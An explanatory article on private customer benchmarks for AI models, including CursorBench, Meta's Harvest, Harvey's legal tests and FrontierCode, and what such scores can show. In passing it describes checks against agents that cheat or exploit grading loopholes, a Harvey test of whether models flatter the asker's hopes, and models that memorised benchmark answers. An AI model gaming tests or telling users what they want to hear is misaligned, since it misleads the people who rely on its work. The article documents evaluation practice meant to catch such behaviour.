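# Private benchmarks kept by companies that use AI models, and what they are worth as independent assessment

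## What customer benchmarks are and who else tests AI models

A customer benchmark is a test that a company builds to decide which AI models to use. The company puts together tasks that resemble its own work, keeps them private, and runs new models on them before it commits money or customers to one. Developers (the companies that train the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) often quote the results when they release a model, and some readers treat those results as independent evidence of how good the model is.

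In the spring of 2026, Amp, which sells a coding agent (a program that writes and changes software on a user's instructions), had to decide whether to replace GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 in the mode it offers for difficult work. Amp's notes on the model, *GPT-5.5*, give results on 102 internal tasks, which Amp calls hard engineering tasks without saying where they come from. GPT-5.5 passed 54 at medium reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4 passed 53 at high effort. Amp puts the cost of the GPT-5.4 run at $225 and of the GPT-5.5 run at $270 in one place and $312 in another, so the new run cost either 20% or 39% more for one extra pass. On Terminal-Bench, a public test that Amp also ran, GPT-5.5 had beaten GPT-5.4 by more than 14 points at medium effort. Amp concluded that "the efficiency story is overstated" but adopted the model because its staff found it easier to steer, and announced the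 change on 4 May (Amp, 2026).

Companies sometimes test other models and keep the one they already use. StrongDM, a software company, evaluated alternatives to its default coding model and found no reason to switch, according to its *Weather Report* (2026), a running log of the models it uses.

In both cases, people based the decision partly on the tests and partly on other grounds. One member of the Amp team argued in August 2025 that such tests are backward-looking and mostly useful for checking that a new model has not broken something that used to work. The owner of a private test can also change it without notice. In April 2026, Amp's *Opus 4.7* reported that the Anthropic model of that name scored about 72% on the company's internal tests. In June, Amp's *Opus 4.8* reported 52% for the same model and 62% for its successor. The most likely explanation is that Amp had made the test harder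 in between. An outsider who compared the 72% with the 62% would conclude that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7.

### The parts of a test

A task is one piece of work together with whatever the model needs to attempt it. In SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to produce the fix. Software tests that the model never sees then check whether the fix works. Most office work has no such automatic check, so the people who build a benchmark write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. A person or a second AI model, called a model judge, can then apply the rubric.

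The harness is the software around the model during the test: its tools, instructions, limits and working files. It can make a large difference to the result. Amp cut its standing instructions roughly in half when it moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 because the newer model needed less detailed guidance. StrongDM warned its readers that one variant of Google's Gemini 3.1 may far outperform another depending on the harness. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and another company with other tools may get a different score.

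Contamination occurs when test material, or something close to it, reaches a model before or during the test, usually through training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the exam questions and answers in advance. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. The standard defence is a held-out set, which is a set of tasks the owner keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. Nearly every customer benchmark is a held-out set, which accounts for much of its appeal to outsiders.

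### The customer as a second party

Customers began testing models later than most other groups. Developers test their own models before release and publish a selection of scores. University groups write many of the public benchmarks. Commercial evaluators such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run many developers' models through the same tests and publish comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, considers this work harder than people appreciate. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute look mainly for dangers, including help with cyberattacks. A customer tests whether a model suits its own product, while these other groups study the model in general.

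Industries that certify boilers and medical devices have long had terms for who does an assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), international standard 17000, defines a first-party assessment as one by the person or organisation that provides the product. Its examples of first parties include investors in the product and people who advertise or promote it. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or even some regulators. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside firm that acts for a purchaser and under the purchaser's control is still doing second-party work.

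(The fit is loose. Conformity assessment, in the standard's sense, means demonstrating that a product meets a stated requirement, and most customer benchmarks state none. They rank models.)

A company that tests a model it may buy is a second party. It has good reason to test accurately as long as it acts on the result, because an inflated score could lead it to buy the wrong model. But its commercial interest also limits what it tests. A maker of coding tools has good reason to check whether a model fixes bugs, but little commercial reason to check whether it would help somebody design a pathogen.

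Companies do not always fit into one category. Cursor, a rival of Amp with a private test called CursorBench, offers every major developer's models alongside its own. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, calls it "an unusually neutral judge" for that reason. By the standard's definitions, Cursor is a second party when it tests Anthropic's model and a first party when it tests its own, and the two models compete for the same users. A customer that held shares in a developer, or let the developer use its name in advertising, would also be closer to a first party.

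### Four questions behind the word "independent"

ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A customer can easily be independent without being impartial. Control also comes in several kinds, so it helps to ask who owns the test, who pays, who controls access to the model, and who decides what to publish.

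Customer benchmarks look strongest on ownership. Amp owns its 102 tasks, and no model developer had a say in them. By contrast, OpenAI paid for the selection of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, reported its own models' scores on them, and later declared the set unfit for use. But a company that owns its tasks may still run them on testing software that belongs to the model's seller. In a mid-2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat, 17% of companies named the model providers' own evaluation tools as their main ones.

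The model use for a private benchmark costs a modest amount. Amp's four published runs cost between $225 and $513 each, according to its table, excluding salaries. A customer that pays for this itself owes the developer nothing for the result, which makes it slightly more independent than one that tests on free credits.

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale, but before then the developer chooses who can test it. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes how the legal AI company Harvey, the app builder Lovable, Shopify and others tried Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Harvey ran its own legal benchmark on the model. Companies in this position know that the developer also decides whether to invite them next time. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, access alone doesn't guarantee much. Developers have promised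 to let outside evaluators in, and Brookings asks how to make the results useful.

Amp published an unwelcome finding about GPT-5.5 on its own website, where OpenAI could not edit it. When a customer's score appears on a developer's launch page, the developer has chosen to include it, though the test behind it may be just as good.

### Why companies stopped relying on public scores

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented failure of a public test. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier set and kept 500, and its scores became the standard figure for developers to quote. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models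 or from the test.

OpenAI took 138 coding tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests called a function by a specific name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

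The second problem was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the task for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the task and the fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks they had seen.

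These findings are solid, with two qualifications. OpenAI audited the tasks that were hardest for its model, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those, and amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The memory test shows that the models had seen some answers, but doesn't measure how many points they gained from it. OpenAI is a first party with a stake in which tests count, but Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

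OpenAI concluded that the field needs more privately written tests. Private tests address the problem of leaked answers, but they can have faulty grading just as easily as public ones. Outsiders were able to find and debate the faulty grading in SWE-bench because anyone could read the tasks.

A public score is also less useful to a buyer when the leading models perform similarly. In July 2026 Amp changed its default from Claude Opus 4.8 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved most of its users from one developer to another overnight. According to Amp's *Who Cares About the Model?*, none of them complained. The company concluded that an engineer working on a single task will no longer notice the difference between the best models. It still benchmarks models because small differences add up across all its users' work, and differences that small are only worth measuring on that work.

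The third complaint is that public scores no longer matched users' experience. Cursor's engineers gave this as their reason for building CursorBench. The mismatch was greater for companies outside software. In *Stop chasing AI benchmarks—create your own*, Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers were announcing models with scores in graduate-level science and competition mathematics, which do little to help a buyer judge a customer-service chatbot. They recommended the example of Salesforce, which had built an internal test around sales and service tasks. Several of these writers are consultants, and some of the companies they mention are past or present clients. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, goes further and presents in-house testing as a competitive advantage.

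Private scores can also miss problems that users notice. In November 2025 Amp made Gemini 3 Pro its main model. It scored 53.7% on Amp's internal tests, far above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37.1%, but customers found its behavior frustrating and expensive. About a week later Amp replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 57.3%. Users' first impressions can be unreliable too. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that most people first thought GPT-5 was weak, but three months later it had turned out to be very strong for coding agents.

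### How many companies test

Fewer companies keep their own benchmarks than the advice to build them would suggest. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents were serving real users. Fifteen had no benchmark, which the study defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, or giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The other five had built their own, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Time was one obstacle, with two teams reporting that they spent months collecting and labelling data. In the accompanying survey, only 31 people answered the question about methods; 74% of them had people check the outputs and 52% used AI models to judge them.

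Twenty teams, found largely through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common the practice is across the economy, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures that way. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* found a higher rate in a larger survey. Of its 1,340 responses, collected in November and December 2025, 52.4% reported running evaluations on test sets before deployment. Another 29.5% reported no evaluation, and the share was still 22.8% among those with agents already in production. LangChain sells testing tools and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so its sample probably leans towards companies that test. "Test set" is also a looser term than the one Pan and colleagues used, and might include a dozen saved prompts.

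The newest figures on how far companies trust their tests come from a June survey by VentureBeat (2026) of 157 companies with 100 or more employees. Half had shipped an AI product that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer, and one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. Seventeen percent had no dedicated evaluation tools, and the same share relied mainly on the providers' tools. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* calls the results directional because the respondents selected themselves.

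The published figures do not count customer benchmarks specifically. The share of companies that have one in the full sense is probably lower than the share that tests, because a team can keep a test set only to catch faults in its own product, not to choose between models.

The others mostly try the model and form an opinion. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on AI models and found practices ranging from such "vibe checks" to systematic evaluation. They defend the vibe check as a sensible response to software that gives different answers to the same question. They also cite an earlier survey of 332 people at Microsoft, in which 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Some interviewees had plenty of test results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from their instructions,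 the documents the system had looked up, or the model.

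## How companies turn their own work into a benchmark

One task in CursorBench consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls active when a program crashed) and the single word "fix". Anthropic, which describes the task in its customer story about Cursor, says the model has to work out what the user wants, find the cause, and check its own repair. Turning a message like this into a task that can grade any model involves most of the steps in building a customer benchmark.

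Cursor starts from finished work. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code (code an engineer has saved into the shared project) back to the request that produced it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's description of its method. For the crash, this would pair the message containing the word "fix" with the change the engineer finally accepted.

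The builders then decide whether to keep the pair. A bug fix is a good candidate because they can check whether the program still crashes. If the message had read "fix this the way we did yesterday", they would probably drop the pair, since a model in a test has no record of yesterday's work. Next they restore the files to their state before the repair, which brings the bug back.

The engineer's fix becomes the reference answer, but a grader can't just check whether new answers match it, because most bugs have several good fixes. The builders need tests that fail on the broken code and pass on any correct fix, or a rubric that a model judge can apply.

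They also need to know that the task works. *Continuous Benchmarks*, an article by the makers of the public test Terminal-Bench, lists several checks. The reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must not succeed. The do-nothing check would catch a crash test that passes even when the bug hasn't been fixed.

The builders eventually replace the task, either because every new model solves it or because the code around it has changed so much that the old crash no longer makes sense.

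### CursorBench: short requests and large changes

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a coding model that Cursor trained itself, also describes CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task needs a change of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. The requests also give the model much less guidance, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests.

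In one published example, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer points to 35 lines of code and some logs and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the model. The fault lies outside those 35 lines, in esbuild, a tool that translates the code into an older form of the language. The translated code keeps the error from an early attempt and raises it again after a later attempt succeeds.

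Another engineer had noticed that some chat responses arrived in repeated, growing fragments, and wanted to know how common this was among 954 saved responses. The model has to write a detector and arrive at the exact count. But the engineer never wrote down what counts as an instance of the bug, and a model that defined it differently would get the task wrong. OpenAI's reviewers found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified. Short requests make a test more realistic, but they also make this fault more likely.

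An agent can reach the right result and still be annoying to work with, so Cursor keeps several smaller tests beside the main one. They cover:

- how the model handles ambiguous requests
- whether it follows instructions from the user, the product and the project's own rules
- whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question
- how well it copes when the user interrupts with new feedback halfway through
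- the quality of its code and comments

For each of these, Cursor's researchers chose a behavior, picked cases that bring it out, and wrote a rubric. The results are useful for finding faults, but they do not show how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the cases. Anthropic describes another task in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the user or accepts the mistake and gets stuck.

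Cursor has expanded its main test as its product has grown. Tasks in the third version involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first. According to the changelog Cursor publishes with its scores, version 3.0 contained edits, bug fixes and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Version 3.1 added planning, code review, bug finding and questions about how a codebase works, and 3.2 added instruction-following and advanced tool use. Version 4.0, the one on Cursor's page in early November 2026, added longer problems, which include carrying out investigations, managing running jobs and following a design.

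Planning and code review often produce no committed code, so tracing commits back to requests would miss many of these tasks. Cursor presumably collects some of them another way.

### REAP and Harvest: an automated pipeline at Meta

Meta's researchers give a much more detailed account in *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pipeline that builds a benchmark from sessions between Meta's programmers and an AI coding assistant, without manual labelling. They started with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with a 132-task benchmark called Harvest.

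The assistant records which of its suggestions a programmer accepted and kept in the final change, which links each change to the conversations that produced it. REAP drops any change that came from more than one conversation. For Harvest, the researchers also kept only conversations in which the programmer sent a single request and the assistant then wrote the code without further help, because the opening message of a longer exchange might not explain the final code.

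Restoring the files is harder at Meta than in a small open-source project, where anyone can load an old version and run it. Meta keeps its code in one very large repository. The search services index only the latest version, and the tools that build the software expire after 30 to 365 days. REAP therefore leaves the code as it is today and reverses only the change the task is about. This fails when later edits conflict with the reversal, which becomes more likely as the change ages. Harvest would slowly shrink if its set of tasks were fixed, so the researchers designed it to be rebuilt at intervals. The reversal could also reveal the answer, because a tool that displays recent local edits could show the model the original change in reverse.

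REAP then removes automated messages, as well as requests that mention the finished change by its number, which the model could look up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the first 4,000 characters of each remaining request and assigns it to one of 17 types. REAP keeps bug fixes, new features and refactoring, but drops documentation, explanations and purely visual changes because software tests can't check them reliably.

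The tests come from those Meta already has. A build service proposes tests that the change might affect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 removes those with no real connection to the changed code. REAP runs the rest three times on the code without the change. The first two runs only warm up the system, and a test qualifies if it fails on the third. The same test passes on the current code, so it can distinguish broken code from repaired code. Programmers call this a fail-to-pass test.

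The order of these steps mattered. At first the researchers ran every candidate test once and checked its relevance afterwards. Some tests failed because of timeouts or lack of memory, so they looked like fail-to-pass tests. Later the same tests passed even when a model had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. When the researchers checked relevance first and then ran the tests several times, the benchmark grew from 108 to 132 tasks and covered more programming languages.

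Jha and Paltenghi checked by hand 100 of the decisions a model made when sorting requests by type, and agreed with 87. In ten of the 13 errors, the model threw out a usable task, which makes the benchmark smaller but not less accurate. The two researchers also agreed with 43 of 50 decisions about whether tests were relevant. That figure deserves less weight, because they had disagreed with each other on 30% of those cases before discussing them.

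Harvest looks quite different from CursorBench, although both come from the daily work of professional programmers. Its median change is 39 lines, about a fifth of CursorBench's. Its most common language is Hack, which Meta developed and few other companies use. Many requests rely on knowledge only insiders have, such as a system's internal name.

### Two decisions that Harvest can inform

Jha and colleagues first used Harvest to compare five models, running each three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 58.2%, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about a point of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. The differences among the top three were no larger than the variation between runs of the same model, so the researchers advise against choosing among them on this evidence. A company with results like these can rule out the weaker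 models and choose among the rest on price, speed or its programmers' preferences.

The other case study held the tasks fixed and changed the harness. The basic version gave the model a few simple tools, while the advanced version gave it about three times as many and did better throughout. The researchers also tried adding context files, where Meta's programmers record coding conventions and other local knowledge. These raised the basic harness's score by 6.4 percentage points but made its runs about 32% slower. They didn't help the advanced harness and sometimes hurt it slightly, apparently because its tools already supplied what the files contained.

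This second result is probably more useful to Meta than the model ranking. No public benchmark could have shown whether Meta's own context files help, and the gain from adding them to the basic harness was several times the gap between the three best models.

### Harvey's legal tests: from single answers to whole files

Legal work has no fail-to-pass tests, so Harvey's lawyers had to write down what a good answer contains. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) starts from time entries, the records lawyers keep of their work in order to bill for it. Harvey's legal researchers turned these entries into requests. Most requests have documents attached, all of which are public. One request is to build a timeline of the events in five trial exhibits and list the contradictions between them.

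Each task has its own rubric. Required points earn positive marks according to their importance, and faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material earn negative ones. The answer score is

(marks earned − marks lost) ÷ positive marks available.

If a rubric offers 20 marks and an answer earns 15 but loses 3 for an invented clause, the answer scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. Harvey interprets this as the model having completed 60% of a lawyer-quality product. A lawyer has to check the model's statements, so a separate source score measures the share of correct statements that the model backs with an accurate reference to a document.

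BigLaw Bench concentrated on tasks that the models of 2024 could do or should have been able to do. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores soon rose from about 60% to about 90%. In response, Harvey planned more than five times as much material, including law from the UK, Australia and Spain. It had also used the old tasks to test whether models' predictions shifted toward what the asker wanted to hear. Its lawyers asked the same question about a contract clause neutrally, then as a party hoping for a loophole, then as the party hoping to benefit from the clause.

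In May 2026 Harvey released a test of longer legal tasks. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that practicing lawyers broke real client matters into the jobs a partner would hand to a junior lawyer. The model receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant, and must produce a finished piece of work. The first public version contained 1,251 tasks and 74,990 criteria, or about 60 per task, according to *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project that used the benchmark.

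One task concerns the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. Some contracts let a customer or supplier end the agreement or change its terms when a company gets a new owner. The model has to find these clauses in eight major contracts and other documents, judge the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the board. Harvey's lawyers planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria to cover them. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the model notices that a particular license stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require the model to add up the financial exposure or reconcile definitions that differ between contracts.

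A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk may change the price or surface after the deal has closed. This is a sound reason to grade the nine issues strictly, but it is less convincing for the formatting criteria, since a partner can correct formatting in a minute.

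Thomson Reuters (2026), which competes with Harvey and has its own test, objects to grading by yes-or-no criteria alone. An answer can cite a real court decision that doesn't support the point it is cited for, and a checklist may miss an error that an experienced lawyer would catch. Thomson Reuters has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is fair, and it applies to any rubric that lists only what an answer must contain. BigLaw Bench's negative marks were one way to address the problem.

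The tasks are modeled on "real client matters", but the company in the example is invented, and Harvey credits Julio Pereyra with a process for generating documents and scenarios in bulk. A law firm's supplier has little choice but to invent material, because client matters are confidential. The benchmark preserves how lawyers divide up their work, but the documents in the folder may be tidier than a real client's.

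Anyone can download the public tasks, including developers that want to train models on them. Harvey therefore also built a private set of 120 tasks across the same 24 practice areas, and Artificial Analysis uses it to test models. The set averages five tasks per area, which is enough for an overall score but too few for a tax lawyer to learn much about how well a model handles tax work.

### FrontierCode: would the maintainer accept it?

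Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the judgment of open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project and may reject code that passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That is more than 6,000 hours of expert time. Cognition keeps the tasks private but lets developers have their models evaluated on them.

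The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and lesser points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. This scoring method falls between those of BigLaw Bench, where every mark counts towards the total, and the Legal Agent Benchmark, where missing a single criterion fails the whole task.

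If the model writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. Another check limits which files the model may touch and how many lines it may change. If a correct solution differs from the reference only in the names it uses, a model adapts the tests to fit it.

Before a task enters the set, its maintainer tries to pass it with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The maintainer also writes a good solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the grading wrongly rejects it. Devin looks for further loopholes. Finally, the maintainer writes four solutions of different quality, whose scores should spread from 0 to 100%. A Cognition researcher then reviews the whole task.

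In one published FrontierCode task, the model has to create a helper function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but the maintainer counts this as a blocker because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where the helper sends its output. Many experienced programmers would agree, though some would accept the change and leave a comment. FrontierCode measures whether code satisfies the people who wrote its rubrics, which is the right measure for a contributor to those 36 projects. A company with less strict coding standards might rank the same models differently.

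### Refreshing the tasks and numbering the versions

All these designs eventually need new tasks. Cursor regularly updates its set as its users' work changes and agents improve, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Harvest depends on rebuilding because old changes can no longer be reversed. New tasks also have the advantage of postdating the models' training.

When a company changes its benchmark's tasks, scores from different versions can't be compared directly, as with Amp's test. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench in Anthropic's customer story. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored only 51.8% on version 4.0 at the same effort setting, almost certainly because the tasks had become harder. As a partial remedy, Jha and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks unchanged between versions and comparing models over time on those alone. Scores within a single version are comparable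 as long as the owner runs every model on the same tasks.

Terminal-Bench has public rules for retiring tasks and numbering versions. Its maintainers retire a task once every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. They change the first digit of the version number when users have to run their models again, and adding tasks or correcting instructions is enough to require this. Under that rule, CursorBench 3.1 and 3.2 would each have needed a new first digit, since both added tasks. A reader who assumes that 3.0 and 3.2 are nearly the same test could easily be misled. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page that archives the scores, labelled version 4.0 as historical in mid-November, so a newer version may exist.

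Version numbers get more confusing when several organizations run the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* added a check for invented facts, so work can meet every criterion and still get no credit. Vals AI also runs private Harvey tasks and calls its current version v1.1, but it made different changes and warns that its results are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's. The public set has grown to 1,749 tasks, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. A score on Harvey's benchmark therefore means little without the evaluator, version and task set.

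### What the filters remove

Building a benchmark from committed code leaves out the sessions that users gave up on, which are probably the ones where a better model would have helped most. Each task in Harvest, for example, began as a session in which the assistant contributed to a change that Meta's programmers approved, so the benchmark excludes work on which the assistant failed completely.

Limiting each task to a single message excludes work that people and models do through conversation, including most long debugging sessions. Cursor's interruption test restores a little of this work. To protect against leaked answers, REAP excludes ordinary requests to fix a change that the programmer identifies by number. The requirement that a change can be reversed cleanly favors recent work and, presumably, code that changes less often.

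The requirement for a fail-to-pass test excludes more work, including documentation, explanations and visual design. It also removes some coding tasks. When a programmer deletes unused code, there is seldom a test that failed beforehand, and REAP's relevance filter kept only about 60% of such tasks, compared with about 84% of requests for new features. Jha and colleagues conclude that Harvest probably leans towards cleaner and better-specified work than Meta's programmers send in general. The share of all their requests that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle might therefore be lower than its top score of 58.2%, because the vague requests are missing. It might also be higher, because requests to explain code are missing too, and these are often easier than requests to change it.

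The legal tests narrow the work by using a closed folder of documents and a rubric. The documents contain everything the model needs, so it never has to call the client or notice that a contract is missing. The rubric's yes-or-no criteria also need settled answers, which leaves little room for questions on which good lawyers disagree. In FrontierCode, the choice of projects is limited mainly by maintainers' time, because a project is included only if someone who knows it well can spend a working week on each task.

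Before applying any of these filters, a company chooses whose work to collect. CursorBench draws on the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, who build an AI coding tool and know how to prompt one. Programmers who maintain decades-old payment software at a bank send different requests about different code, and CursorBench contains none of those requests.

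## What a score measures and how precise it is

Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Claude Fable 5 on the same programming tasks in two harnesses. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that 59.8% of the model's patches worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ThreatCluster's *Endorlabs Benchmarking Claude Fable 5 Reveals Harness Impact on Security Outcomes* gives 72.6% for Cursor. In July, a smaller model, Sonnet 5, showed the opposite pattern, according to *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026). It did better in Claude Code than in Cursor, where it often ran out of time and 63.1% of its patches worked. If "better" refers to the share of working patches, Fable 5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 in Cursor but lower in Claude Code.

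A customer benchmark normally uses the company's own harness, which the company may have spent a lot of effort fitting to each model. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that Cursor spends weeks on this when it gets a model before launch. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches and Anthropic trains its models to replace strings of text, so Cursor gives each model the tool it was trained to use. Its engineers also use offline tests to find where a model makes mistakes, and adjust the instructions. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 notes that Cursor attributes part of that model's CursorBench score to better prompts and harness changes. Cursor's users benefit from this tuning, so a score meant for them should reflect it, but people who use the model through another product don't get Cursor's tuning.

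The model name attached to a score can be misleading. Fable 5 refuses some requests, and an evaluator can either count a refusal as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis chose the second option and used Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, so its "Fable 5" score reflects the performance of both models.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness matters across 22 benchmarks and about 31,000 runs. It used a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. At 1, the ranking would survive a change of test conditions, and at 0 it is all noise. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models alone.

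More tasks would barely help. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(fit) ÷ h),

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(fit) is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks has dropped out. A customer benchmark usually has h = 1, so if the two variances were equal, its reliability as a ranking of models could never exceed 0.5. Three harnesses would raise the ceiling to 0.75. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

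The mix of tasks also affects the score. Suppose model A solves 80% of bug fixes and 40% of planning tasks, while model B solves 70% and 60%. If a company's benchmark is four-fifths bug fixes and one-fifth planning tasks, A scores 72% and B scores 68%, so the company will buy A. With equal numbers of each task, B leads by 65% to 60%. An outsider who knows only the totals can't redo this calculation for their own work, so a breakdown by task type is often more useful to them than a more precise total.

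### Offline scores and live users

Cursor also compares its offline scores with what happens in its product. It runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time, and uses two main measures to compare the results. One is Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error message wasn't. Heule and Katz describe these experiments as tests of changes to the harness, and write that even the best benchmarks "only approximate real usage".

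In March 2026 Cursor published a chart comparing models' scores on CursorBench and on public tests with a live measure, and concluded that CursorBench matches the live results more closely. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, considers this the most important chart in Cursor's post, because makers of public tests have no users to check their rankings against. The argument is good, but the chart is weak evidence for anyone outside Cursor, because Cursor chose the models, the live measure and the public tests.

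The numbers outsiders have read off the chart are also unreliable. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* gives GLM-5's CursorBench score as about 49, but Cursor's own table lists 42.7. The paper also reports that lower is better on the live measure, with GPT-5.4 at about 40 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 at about 29. That would mean users preferred the weaker model, which is the opposite of Cursor's point.

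The same commentary reports that readers on the forum Hacker News could not work out what CursorBench measures, and that other reviewers objected that nobody outside Cursor could tell general ability from a good fit with Cursor's environment. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing and development agency, argues that a vendor that controls the tasks, the limits and the harness cannot offer the independence of SWE-bench Verified. The worry about control is reasonable, though SWE-bench Verified was a poor comparison because OpenAI had abandoned it three months earlier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's model Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Cursor trains its models in its own harness, so one would expect them to have an advantage on CursorBench even if the test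 is honest. On version 4.0 of the benchmark, Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 27.7%, in 73rd place out of 81 configurations, most of them newer models.

GitHub Copilot's developers published a much fuller comparison of offline and live results in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026). It covers five offline tests and 20 completed A/B experiments on candidate models that suggest edits as a programmer types. The developers calculated rank correlations, which run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). None was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. On one test, candidates with higher scores tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the project's two phases. The test may have given higher scores to models that interrupt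 more often.

These results are weaker evidence against the offline tests than they look, because each correlation rests on about ten experiments and the candidates had already done well enough on those tests to be worth trying on users. Such selection weakens correlations, which is also why entrance exam scores predict grades poorly among students admitted to a selective university. Copilot also shows how much the surrounding software matters to users. In one experiment, dismissed suggestions were 12% higher with the final model than with the existing system. In another, which combined the same model with four changes to the editor software, they were 10% lower. Neither figure is secure on its own, because each barely passes the usual test of significance and the researchers were checking 12 measures.

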